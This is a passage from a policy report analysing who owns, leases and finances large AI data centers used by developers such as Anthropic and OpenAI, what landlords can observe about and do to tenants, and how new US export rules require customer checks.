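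Eighteen buildings were running at the New Carlisle campus by October 2026, and another 14 are expected in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that the campus was part of a larger system, with Amazon's capacity for Anthropic spread over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania.

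A safety condition here would need only one contract, between Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon also knows far more than a landlord would, because it runs the computers and bills for them. But Amazon is both Anthropic's supplier and a major investor in it, so turning Anthropic away would lose Amazon sales and hurt its investment. Nobody else in the building could act if Amazon chose not to.

Amazon may not remain the owner. In November it agreed to sell 13 buildings in Indiana and Mississippi to Blackstone's data center trust. They average 50 megawatts each, close to New Carlisle's average of 58. If the sale includes buildings that Anthropic uses, their new owner will have no contract with Anthropic and will own only the powered shells.

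### SpaceX rents to its competitors

SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, owns the chips at both Colossus sites in Memphis. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic as one of three users of the newer site from June 2026. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, so Anthropic and Google both depend partly on a competitor in AI models.

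Computing agreements can be much shorter than building leases. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, either side can end one of SpaceX's agreements on 90 days' notice after a date in 2026. That right gives a supplier power over its customer, because it could end the deal over safety concerns even if the contract has no safety condition. But doing so would look as self-interested as a refusal by a landlord partly owned by the customer's rival.

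Another customer, the coding company Cursor, signed with SpaceX in April 2026. By June, within ten weeks of signing, SpaceX had announced an agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

### Anthropic's borrowed chips

Anthropic leases space from Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in Barker, New York, where Google backs Fluidstack's leases. A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform buys Google AI chips, known as TPUs, for the site and leases them directly to Anthropic for five years.

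Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV for more than a gigawatt of chips. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent, partly because Broadcom does not guarantee it and partly because those lenders are repaid last.

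These lenders are closer to a frontier developer than any other financier in the table. Their borrower contracts directly with Anthropic, so a condition would have to pass through only the loan and the chip lease. The lenders also release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. They couldn't add a safety test to those stages now without Anthropic's consent, but a future deal could include one from the start. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028, for customers that include OpenAI.

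Fluidstack leases five sites for Anthropic with a total capacity of 1,428 megawatts, most of which has yet to open. The sites' project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion with Google's backing. Google therefore indirectly guarantees Anthropic's rent, and it also designs chips for Anthropic, invests in it and competes with it.

### How much capacity has an independent landlord?

The next table divides each developer's capacity by who owns the building. Any site that OpenAI and Microsoft share counts in full for both, because the split is unknown. Anthropic's total leaves out Colossus 2 for the same reason.

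| Developer | Capacity counted (MW) | Independent landlord | Hyperscaler that invests in the developer | Competitor | The developer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,829 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1,871 | 11% | 71% | 18% | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1,005 | 63% | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Meta | 1,254 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SpaceX | 1,246 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Google appears to own at least 90 percent of its listed computing, apart from what it rents from SpaceX.

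The 80 percent figure for OpenAI overstates how closely the company is tied to its landlords. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* identifies Microsoft as the tenant at that site. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft supplies 55 percent of OpenAI's listed computing capacity, and Oracle supplies 45 percent.

Anthropic's figures depend heavily on two unknowns. If Anthropic uses half of Colossus 2, SpaceX's share of its capacity rises from 18 to 39 percent. If all 13 buildings in Amazon's sale serve Anthropic, the share with an independent landlord rises from 11 to 46 percent.

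The 5 percent of Meta's capacity held by outside owners is the QTS building at Prometheus, assuming it is the average size of the six conventional buildings there. That share will grow. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects that three buildings owned by Vantage will open there in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 megawatts at Hyperion by the end of 2029, in buildings that Blue Owl's funds mostly own. If Meta opened only its planned expansions at the listed sites, outside owners would then hold about 60 percent of its capacity.

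The largest sites also supply only part of the computing that developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The listed sites then had about 640,000, some of which Microsoft used, so they supplied at most 37 percent of OpenAI's computing. For Anthropic, the maximum share was about 58 percent. The rest was in cloud regions and smaller leased halls, where there may be more landlords and developers may be harder to trace.

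### How many landlords a rule would need to bind

Independent landlords hold about 1,731 of the 6,200 megawatts in the site table, or 28 percent. Their share falls to about 23 percent if Google is included and the share is measured by computing power rather than megawatts.

The Abilene joint venture has 48 percent of the leased capacity, QTS has 40 percent, and TeraWulf has the rest. The two largest landlords together have 88 percent, though neither has half. Blackstone, which owns QTS, also backs the company whose campus the Abilene site stands on. If Amazon's sale covers only listed sites, Blackstone's trust and QTS would together hold 57 percent of the leased total, so a rule binding that one investment group would cover more than half of it.

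The leased sites have so few landlords that they would be easy to regulate, but a rule limited to landlords would miss nearly three-quarters of the listed capacity. A rule for chip owners would cover more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That supports starting with the companies that run the computers, as the 2023 and 2024 proposals do. Landlords could still provide a second record of where large clusters are, which would be useful if a cloud provider filed a false report.

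When a developer owns the data center it uses, no landlord has a second record to confirm what the developer reports. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, so an inspector there would have to rely on the utility, satellite images or a legal right to enter.

### Whose name is on the lease

A landlord that leases to a hyperscaler may have no record of which AI developer uses the building. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), which announced Abilene's second round of financing, named the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler". Everyone involved knew that OpenAI would use the site, because a president had announced the project. The landlord of a less famous project would have no such announcement to rely on.

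Outsiders may not even know who a data center's tenant is. QTS is building a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that could hold the equivalent of more than two million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* added Meta as the campus's likely user only on October 30, 2026, and marks that as speculative. QTS knows who signed the lease, so requiring it to report the tenant would settle who that is, which satellite images can't do.

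Such a duty would work less well for Microsoft's Fairwater sites. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the network serves OpenAI, Mistral AI and xAI as well as Microsoft's own models. QTS could truthfully report "Microsoft" even if the company using the computers changed from week to week. Microsoft also designed the sites to train a single model together, so a training run in QTS's Georgia buildings may also be running partly in Wisconsin, where QTS has no rights.

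### How quickly the arrangements change

OpenAI's computing capacity tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI keeps adding suppliers to support this growth, and Microsoft, once its exclusive cloud provider, is now one of several.

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI shelved plans to use an 800-megawatt expansion at Abilene, after talks over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs. Later that month, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take two new buildings next door. A landlord with good land and power can evidently withstand losing a prospective tenant, so it has more freedom to set terms before signing a lease than afterward, when its debts constrain it.

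Financiers are also replaceable. Blue Owl pulled out of Oracle's Michigan campus for OpenAI when lenders asked for stricter lease and debt terms, according to Blockspace's *Funding stalls for Oracle's Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out*, which cites the Financial Times. Blackstone later became a sponsor, and the project sold its $14 billion of notes. Blue Owl's reasons were commercial, but another financier could have replaced it just as well if it had refused on safety grounds.

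Some tenants become owners. Google bought a site in Wyoming from Crusoe after Crusoe had chosen the land, secured approvals and planned the power supply. A purchase like that would end a safety condition written into a lease, but a condition attached to a permit might pass to the buyer.

Developers have also begun to sign leases themselves. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data center plan in November 2025 (O'Brien 2025, *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers*). In July 2026 it leased a Kentucky campus directly from TeraWulf for 20 years, at a cost of about $19 billion (Constellation Research, *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*). In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

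When a developer leases directly from a landlord instead of going through a hyperscaler, the landlord knows which developer it is dealing with and can write terms that bind it. But these landlords have strong reasons to be lenient. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced in August with Singapore's state investor GIC, exists to build data centers for Anthropic, its anchor tenant at every site, so it could hardly threaten to find another tenant. Its owners will provide most of the equity for each project, though, and they and Anthropic have not yet identified the sites, so the owners can ask for terms in each new lease before they spend the money.

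## What can a landlord see and do once a tenant has moved in?

A landlord can usually tell how much power an AI tenant's computers draw and who enters the building, but it can't tell what the computers are working on. The lease gives it firm rights to collect rent but almost none over the models that run there. Even to evict a tenant for not paying rent, it normally has to give notice, allow time to pay, and go to court if the tenant refuses to leave.

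### The terms of a wholesale lease

Most data center leases are private, but securities law sometimes requires a publicly traded landlord to publish one. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains the lease it signed in August 2025 with the neocloud CoreWeave for a building in Ellendale, North Dakota. The building has six halls of 25 megawatts each. In the public copy, Applied Digital blacked out the rent, the length of the term, and the clauses on confidentiality and the landlord's access.

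Lease terms are normally long. A property lawyer told Facilities Dive (2026) that 15 years is standard, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in $7B AI Infrastructure Agreement with CoreWeave* gives about the same length for two earlier leases on the campus. CoreWeave can extend the published lease three times, by five years each, on the same terms except for rent. If the first term is also about 15 years, CoreWeave could refuse any new safety condition its landlord proposes until about 30 years have passed. Both sides can still agree to reopen a lease. In March 2026 Applied Digital made new agreements to strengthen its tenants' credit at two of its three Ellendale data centers, according to its *Form 8-K/A* (2026).

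Rent depends on power more than floor space. CoreWeave pays a monthly rate for each kilowatt it reserves, used or not, and pays separately for the electricity the building consumes. In return, the landlord promises reliable power and cooling. BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026) describes 99.999 percent uptime as the minimum that AI tenants now expect. That allows about five minutes of interruption a year, so a landlord that switched off a hall for one hour would use up more than ten years' allowance.

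Tenants commonly restrict who may enter their halls, and this includes the landlord's own staff. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes three ways to divide the work of running a data center. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's equipment, or only the building and its shared systems. In the third arrangement, the tenant runs nearly everything and may keep the landlord out once the shell is finished. KBRA's *Data Center Leases* (2026) reports that operational control is shifting to hyperscale tenants under leases of this third kind.

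Bishop and Kuschel note that many tenants also don't want the public to know who they are, and that some limit which third parties the landlord may tell. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* identifies the tenant leasing 191 megawatts in Rockdale, Texas, only as "a leading frontier AI lab".

TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), a contract between a TeraWulf subsidiary, its tenant Fluidstack and Google, requires the parties to keep even its existence confidential. A party may disclose information when the law requires it, but must first warn the other parties if it legally can. A landlord bound by such a clause could answer a regulator's demand, but might breach its contract by volunteering the same facts. To act as a whistleblower, it would need a law that required or protected the report.

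CoreWeave's lease permits operating computer and communications equipment and "general datacenter use", which covers training any model. The landlord, Applied Digital, can change the building's rules for safety, cleanliness and good order, but not in a way that interferes with this use. It also promised not to do anything that would result in a law limiting this use, unless CoreWeave consents. If Applied Digital successfully campaigned for an AI safety law that did so, CoreWeave could therefore bring a claim against it.

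CoreWeave must obey all applicable laws in its use of the building, and so must the companies it allows to install equipment there. That would probably cover a future AI safety statute. But the lease defines customers who use CoreWeave's computers over a network separately, and doesn't list them among the parties whose conduct CoreWeave must answer for. If an AI developer renting those computers broke the law, the landlord might have no claim against CoreWeave. (A landlord that knowingly helped with a crime could face liability of its own, whatever the lease provides.)

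CoreWeave needs the landlord's consent to sublet a hall, and the landlord can't unreasonably withhold it. CoreWeave must identify the new occupant and provide its financial accounts, and the landlord may reasonably ask who owns the occupant. But CoreWeave can let customers install their own equipment without asking, and selling computing over a network isn't subletting. CoreWeave stated that it was not on a US sanctions list, and export rules can require further attestations about who uses the chips.

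At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, four contracts separate the landowner from the company using the computers. The landowner leases to one company, which subleases to another, which leases to Fluidstack, which serves the end customer.

CoreWeave defaults if it fails to pay rent after a written warning, or if it breaks another term and doesn't fix the problem in time. If the fix will take longer, CoreWeave avoids default by starting promptly and continuing diligently. Bishop and Kuschel report that data center tenants often ask for extra notices and more time to fix problems, and that they contest landlords' right to terminate even after a default.

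### Who writes the lease

Hyperscalers have often supplied the first draft of the lease. In Bisnow's *Big Tech Holds The Aces*, a report from September 2023, the lawyer Melissa Vandewater says that they hand landlords their own documents and that "you're going to have to live with 80% of it". Vacancy was low then too, which should have favored landlords, but they couldn't risk losing a hyperscaler because few companies could lease a whole campus and had credit that lenders would accept.

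Lease terms have since shifted somewhat in landlords' favor. In October 2025, DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) reported that tenants were increasingly asking for rights to leave early, and that some had used such rights that year, leaving buildings empty. By August 2026, landlords were limiting these rights because lenders wouldn't finance a lease that might end in 18 months, the lawyer Peter Bergan told Facilities Dive. *Data Center Tenants Take On More Risk In $3 Trillion Market* (Innis, 2026) reports that hyperscalers are also taking on more construction risk.

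However, GlobeSt's *AI Spurs Shorter Data Center Leases* (2026) cites a Moody's report that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle are negotiating shorter leases, often with options to renew, to match the life of their equipment. Tenants' credit may explain the difference. Meta can offer bondholders a guarantee in place of a long lease, as it did at Hyperion, while a tenant with less money has to commit for longer.

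Landlords have used their new bargaining power to secure the rent rather than to influence what tenants do. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) advises landlords to settle the lease terms that affect a bond's rating before signing, when changes cost nothing extra. A safety condition that let the landlord end the lease would work against that advice, because investors would have to price in the risk that the rent would stop.

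Neoclouds have less power over the first draft of a lease. The same Dallas law firm receives copies of notices to the landlord under both CoreWeave's lease and TeraWulf's agreement, and some clause numbers match, so the two landlords may have started from the same template. Clause 15.1.3 of Fluidstack's lease covers the tenant's insolvency. In CoreWeave's lease, that clause reads "Intentionally Deleted", so CoreWeave may have had enough bargaining power to get it removed.

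A company renting a few racks in a retail colocation site usually signs the provider's standard contract with little negotiation. That contract often includes an acceptable-use policy and lets the provider suspend service for a violation. A retail provider could add a customer check by changing its standard terms as contracts came up for renewal, while a wholesale landlord would have to negotiate it with each large tenant.

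### What a landlord can observe

The landlord learns most when it runs the power and cooling itself, as Applied Digital does for CoreWeave.

| What the landlord can observe | How it finds out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Meters and monthly bills | Which jobs the computers run |
| Heat | The cooling plant | The same, since almost all the electricity turns into heat |
| Deliveries | Guards and loading docks | What software the equipment will run |
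| Staff and visitors | Keycards and cameras | Users who connect remotely |
| Network connections | Orders to link the tenant to carriers | The content of the traffic, which is usually encrypted |

In CoreWeave's building, connections to carriers have to go through the landlord, in one of two dedicated rooms, so the landlord can count them and identify the carriers. It may also record everyone entering or leaving the building. If the utility agrees, CoreWeave can take over the electricity contract at any time, and the landlord would then stop receiving the bills.

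None of this reveals the model, the data used to train it or the customer behind the job, because that information is in software that the tenant or its customers control. BCLP describes a similar split in legal responsibility, in which the landlord is responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, and the tenant for its servers and the AI models on them.

An electricity meter that takes readings often enough could show the regular rise and fall in power use during training, which monthly bills average out. This happens because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. In full-scale training, the swings can be large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites changes of tens of megawatts while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model.

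A meter detects a repeating schedule, and Kimpson and colleagues found that other work with a similar rhythm can trigger their detector. The method may be less useful if training and inference become more alike, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they might.

### How much computing a building could do

A landlord that knows the power draw can estimate how quickly a building could complete a very large training run. For example, a 200-megawatt site might have 160 megawatts for computers. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, that is enough for 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, together they perform 10<sup>20</sup>. At that rate, they would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order.

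Published figures can replace these round numbers. The CoreWeave lease provides 150 megawatts for computers. Epoch AI estimates that another building on the same campus can run the equivalent of 69,000 H100 chips on 50 megawatts. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies that each H100 performs about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

| Step | Round numbers | Published figures |
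|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 160 MW | 150 MW |
| Chips | 100,000 | 207,000 H100 equivalents |
| Useful operations a second | 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 12 days | 26 days |

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the chips' useful speed. The round numbers imply that each H100 equivalent performs about 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly double the speed in Heim and colleagues' estimate. The real speed depends on how well the developer's software keeps the chips busy, which the landlord can't measure. The landlord can therefore tell that the building could pass the threshold in weeks, but not whether it would take 12 days or 26.

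This is an estimate of capacity. The same 150 megawatts could power a chatbot used by millions of people, thousands of small jobs for different customers, or half of a training run whose other half is in another state. The power draw could look equally high in each case. A regulator could use the estimate to decide which buildings to ask about, but someone with access to the tenant's records would have to explain what the computers are being used for.

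### What a landlord can do to a tenant

A landlord that learned of something alarming would have four main options.

| Option | Notice and court process | What the landlord risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to lease | None before signing, unless it has already promised the space | This tenant's rent |
| Suspend a service, such as new network connections | Whatever the contract requires; no court order if it clearly allows the suspension | Rent credits, damages and the tenant's departure |
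| Terminate the lease | Written notice, time to fix the breach, notice to any guarantor with rights, and a court case if the tenant stays | The remaining rent, plus damages if a court finds the grounds inadequate |
| Cut the power | A clear contractual right, or a court order | An emergency order to restore it, plus damages |

Cutting the power is physically the easiest step for a landlord that runs the electrical room, but legally the riskiest. Whinstone, a subsidiary of Riot Platforms, tried it on its tenant Rhodium, a Bitcoin miner in Rockdale, Texas. Whinstone sued over unpaid fees, seeking more than $26 million, according to CapEdge's *Legacy Hosting Customer Disputes*. In November 2023 it terminated the contracts and cut off Rhodium's electricity. A court ordered Whinstone to restore the power the next month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Riot Resolves Rhodium Legal Battle With $185M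 Asset Acquisition*.

Whinstone had sent several notices of default, which Rhodium disputed. In December 2024 the judge in Rhodium's bankruptcy ruled that none of the contracts should have been terminated, according to The Energy Mag's *Rhodium Sold Temple Bitcoin Mine for $40M; co-CEO Departs* (2024). Unpaid fees are among the clearest grounds a landlord can have for ending a contract, and Whinstone still lost. A landlord that cut the power because it thought a model was dangerous would be acting on grounds its lease probably doesn't mention.

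The dispute ended in a purchase. In March 2025, Riot proposed to pay $185 million in a deal covering the lawsuits, Rhodium's mining machines and 125 megawatts of power capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Seeks to Acquire Rhodium’s Rockdale Bitcoin Mining Assets in $185M Deal* (2025). That December, the bankruptcy court approved a plan that included the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025). The $185 million overstates the cost of the wrongful termination because Riot also got valuable property.

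Riot also paid SBI Crypto, another former customer at Rockdale, $20 million in cash to settle a lawsuit over a colocation agreement that ended in 2021. The Energy Mag's *Riot Settles SBI Crypto’s Bitcoin Mining Hosting Dispute for $20M* (2026) reports that the case lasted from April 2023 until it reached trial in February 2026.

CoreWeave's lease bars either side from claiming lost profits and caps most other damages at an amount missing from the public copy. CoreWeave would therefore have good reason to seek a court order to keep the power on instead of waiting for compensation. It could also end the lease if the landlord failed to correct a breach.

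The rent would then be the landlord's biggest loss. The two earlier CoreWeave leases bring in roughly $7 billion over 15 years for 250 megawatts, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the 150-megawatt building would earn about $280 million a year. Applied Digital also guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations under the lease, so a dispute could cost the parent money too.

State laws differ on whether a commercial landlord may lock out a tenant without a court order, and the tenant can contest whether it defaulted. Suing to evict the tenant avoids the risks of a lockout but takes time. If the tenant files for bankruptcy, federal law automatically halts most efforts to evict it. In its lease with CoreWeave, the landlord also waived the right to seize the company's chips as security for unpaid rent.

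Ending a lease may also fail to stop the computers. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's subsidiary must give Google at least 30 days' notice before ending Fluidstack's lease for a default unrelated to rent, and Google can then take over as tenant. If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent during the first six years, Google generally has to take over once the halls hold equipment able to use at least half their planned power. Law Insider reproduces a contract in which Google sought a similar option at a Fluidstack site in Colorado City, Texas.

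After a takeover, Google must also offer Fluidstack's largest customers (those needing at least 200 megawatts) up to 12 months of continued access on commercially reasonable terms. The clause protects customers if Fluidstack fails, but it makes no exception for a customer whose own conduct caused the default. An AI developer that the landlord wanted to remove could therefore stay for up to another year.

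### If a lender takes the building

A mortgage often ranks ahead of a lease, so a lender that forecloses can sometimes end the lease and evict a tenant that has always paid. Large tenants therefore ask for a *subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement*. The tenant accepts that its lease ranks behind the mortgage and agrees to treat whoever takes over the building as its landlord. In exchange, the lender promises to leave the tenant in place as long as the tenant isn't in default.

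CoreWeave agreed to let a mortgage rank ahead of its lease only if the lender made this promise. The site already had a mortgage from a group represented by the Japanese bank SMBC, so the lease gave CoreWeave the right to leave if SMBC didn't sign in time and the landlord didn't clear the debt. Lenders want these agreements too, and Clifford Chance reports that a bond without one gets a lower rating under Moody's method.

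A lender that forecloses takes over the lease much as the original landlord signed it. It can enforce a safety condition already in the lease, but can't add one simply because it now controls the building.

### Three kinds of operator

A *wholesale landlord* knows its direct tenant and the physical facts about the site, but often not the developer whose models run there. It can physically do more than it may lawfully do, and it depends on a few tenants for its income. A tenant it refused would struggle to find another site in the short run, because suitable space is scarce. According to Facilities Dive, customers had already leased 80.4 percent of the capacity under construction in the main US markets by mid-2026, and the rest would last about six months. But if the developer is a cloud company's customer, the cloud company can move the developer's work to another building without anyone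 signing a new lease.

Staff at a *retail colocation firm* may install or restart customers' equipment, so they can see what hardware a customer has, though not what the software does. The firm can often suspend a customer under its standard contract, and losing one of hundreds costs it little. But a customer with a few racks can move them to a competitor fairly quickly. Frontier training needs wholesale space, so retail firms are better placed to check the identity of smaller users, including any who spread a larger job over many sites.

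*An operator that also runs the servers*, such as a neocloud in its own building, has the billing records and control over individual accounts that the compute-provider proposals relied on. It also has the same limited view of a developer's safety work. It earns money from every chip-hour it sells, and a customer it refuses may find another cloud provider more easily than a cloud provider could find another 150-megawatt building.

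## What customer checks do US export controls demand of data centers?

US export controls now require a license to supply advanced AI chips to an overseas data center that provides a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. To know whether they need one, chip sellers and data centers have to find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns those customers. The checks concern nationality and military use, not whether a developer manages the risks of its models. They also appear not to cover chips installed in the United States, where all the large AI sites described earlier are.

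### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country.

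Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary could not buy the chips without a license, but it could still rent chips that a Singaporean company owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. It requires a license to supply the chips or to change how a data center uses them, but it doesn't treat remote access itself as an export. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, without prior public comment, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

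The license requirement applies to anyone who exports the chips, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing to a *restricted company*. Here, that means a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

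Under this test, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company is restricted, but the Shanghai office of a French company is not. A data center therefore has to trace a customer's ownership to the top of the corporate group, because an address is a poor guide to whether the customer is restricted. The rule's summary directs data centers and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for indirect ownership or control. Control can be harder to find than ownership, because an investor may direct a company through a contract or a board seat without being its parent.

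Under US export regulations, *knowledge* includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and the government can infer it if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who rents computing from its buyer. But a seller that made reasonable checks and was deceived might lack the knowledge that triggers the license requirement, so the case could depend on the quality of its records.

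### How much computing triggers the rule

Computing counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip supports several number lengths, the regulations use the one that gives the highest TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, which would draw roughly 1 megawatt in the eight-chip servers described earlier. The table repeats the calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

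| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Approximate power, excluding cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 0.6 MW |
| B300, in a GB300 system | 60,000 | 200 | 0.4 MW |

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so three racks are enough to exceed the threshold. As chips improve, a customer can cross it with less equipment.

The threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. At the speed Heim and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They could still run an advanced model for many users or adapt an existing model to a new task. The bureau says the rule is aimed at both training and running advanced models.

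If a building as large as CoreWeave's in North Dakota were overseas, a restricted company would cross the threshold by using less than half a percent of it. A landlord could not detect that use from the electricity meter. Only the cloud provider's account records would show it.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the computing provided by "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If two linked sites each provided 7,000,000 TPP to the same Chinese company, the total of 14,000,000 would require a license. The law firm suggests operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from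 the rest.

Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for restricted "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity", so a data center can't be sure that each Chinese customer has its own allowance. TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long a customer uses them. On its face, the limit would allow a customer to use 700 H100s all year but not 800 for a week. Banks faced a similar problem with the $10,000 reporting threshold. Morrison Foerster urges the industry to comment on how the computing limit works.

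### When a customer or its use changes

The rule also applies when a data center operator lawfully bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company. If the new service would exceed the threshold, someone must get a license even though the chips aren't moving. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original purchase. A cloud provider therefore has to keep checking after the equipment arrives. It has to watch for new customers, growing accounts and changes of ownership, since a Chinese company might buy an existing customer.

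The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To apply this exemption, a data center has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. It might need access to the customer's code, or a statement from the customer, to tell a recommender system from a language model. A dishonest customer could say it is renting chips for shopping recommendations and use them for something else.

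Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that, a data center that keeps serving them without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to an operator that doesn't plan to buy more US chips, although new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told *bona fide* data center operators that they could keep using chips they already held if they otherwise followed the rules. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* discusses this assurance as a possible safe harbor and says it offers "some comfort". Less than six months later, the November rule gave some of those operators a deadline. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "contestable assertions"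 about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Operators could answer that they relied on the bureau's own advice from 2009 and 2014.

### Whom the rule binds

The duties fall differently on each company in the chain.

| Company | When it needs a license | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Before shipping, if it has knowledge that the data center will provide significant computing to restricted companies | How much checking is enough if the buyer lies |
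| Chip owner | Before it transfers the chips to a covered use | Whether a company that only finances and leases out chips is responsible when the user's customers change |
| Cloud provider | Before it starts providing such a service with chips it already has, or by February 17 for an existing service | How to count linked sites, short rentals and several small customers |
| Landlord that owns only the building | Probably never | Whether it counts as the "owner" or "operator" of the data center |

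The rule's explanation creates the uncertainty about landlords. When a data center's use changes, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get the license. The final words suggest that the duty belongs to whoever controls the chips and changes their use. A landlord that rents out a hall doesn't do this, and it couldn't truthfully complete a license application about customers it has never met.

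On the other hand, a landlord owns the data center in the ordinary sense, and in colocation the chips sit in its building, protected by its guards. So a careful landlord overseas would ask each tenant to confirm that the tenant doesn't serve restricted companies, or that it has a license. The landlord would have to trust the answer, because it can't see the tenant's accounts. If the bureau wants landlords to do more, it could say so when it revises the rule.

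A longstanding provision of the export regulations forbids anyone to store, service or finance controlled goods while knowing of a violation involving them. A landlord that kept powering a data hall after seeing proof that its tenant had obtained the chips illegally could break this rule, whether or not the November rule covers it. Tenants usually promise to obey the law, and that promise would give the landlord grounds to act, subject to the lease's procedures.

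The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. Sending a chip from a US factory to a data center in Texas isn't an export, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. A US data center that rents chips to a Chinese company therefore probably needs no license under this rule, although other controls bar Americans from supporting certain foreign military and weapons programs.

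### Checks passed down the supply chain

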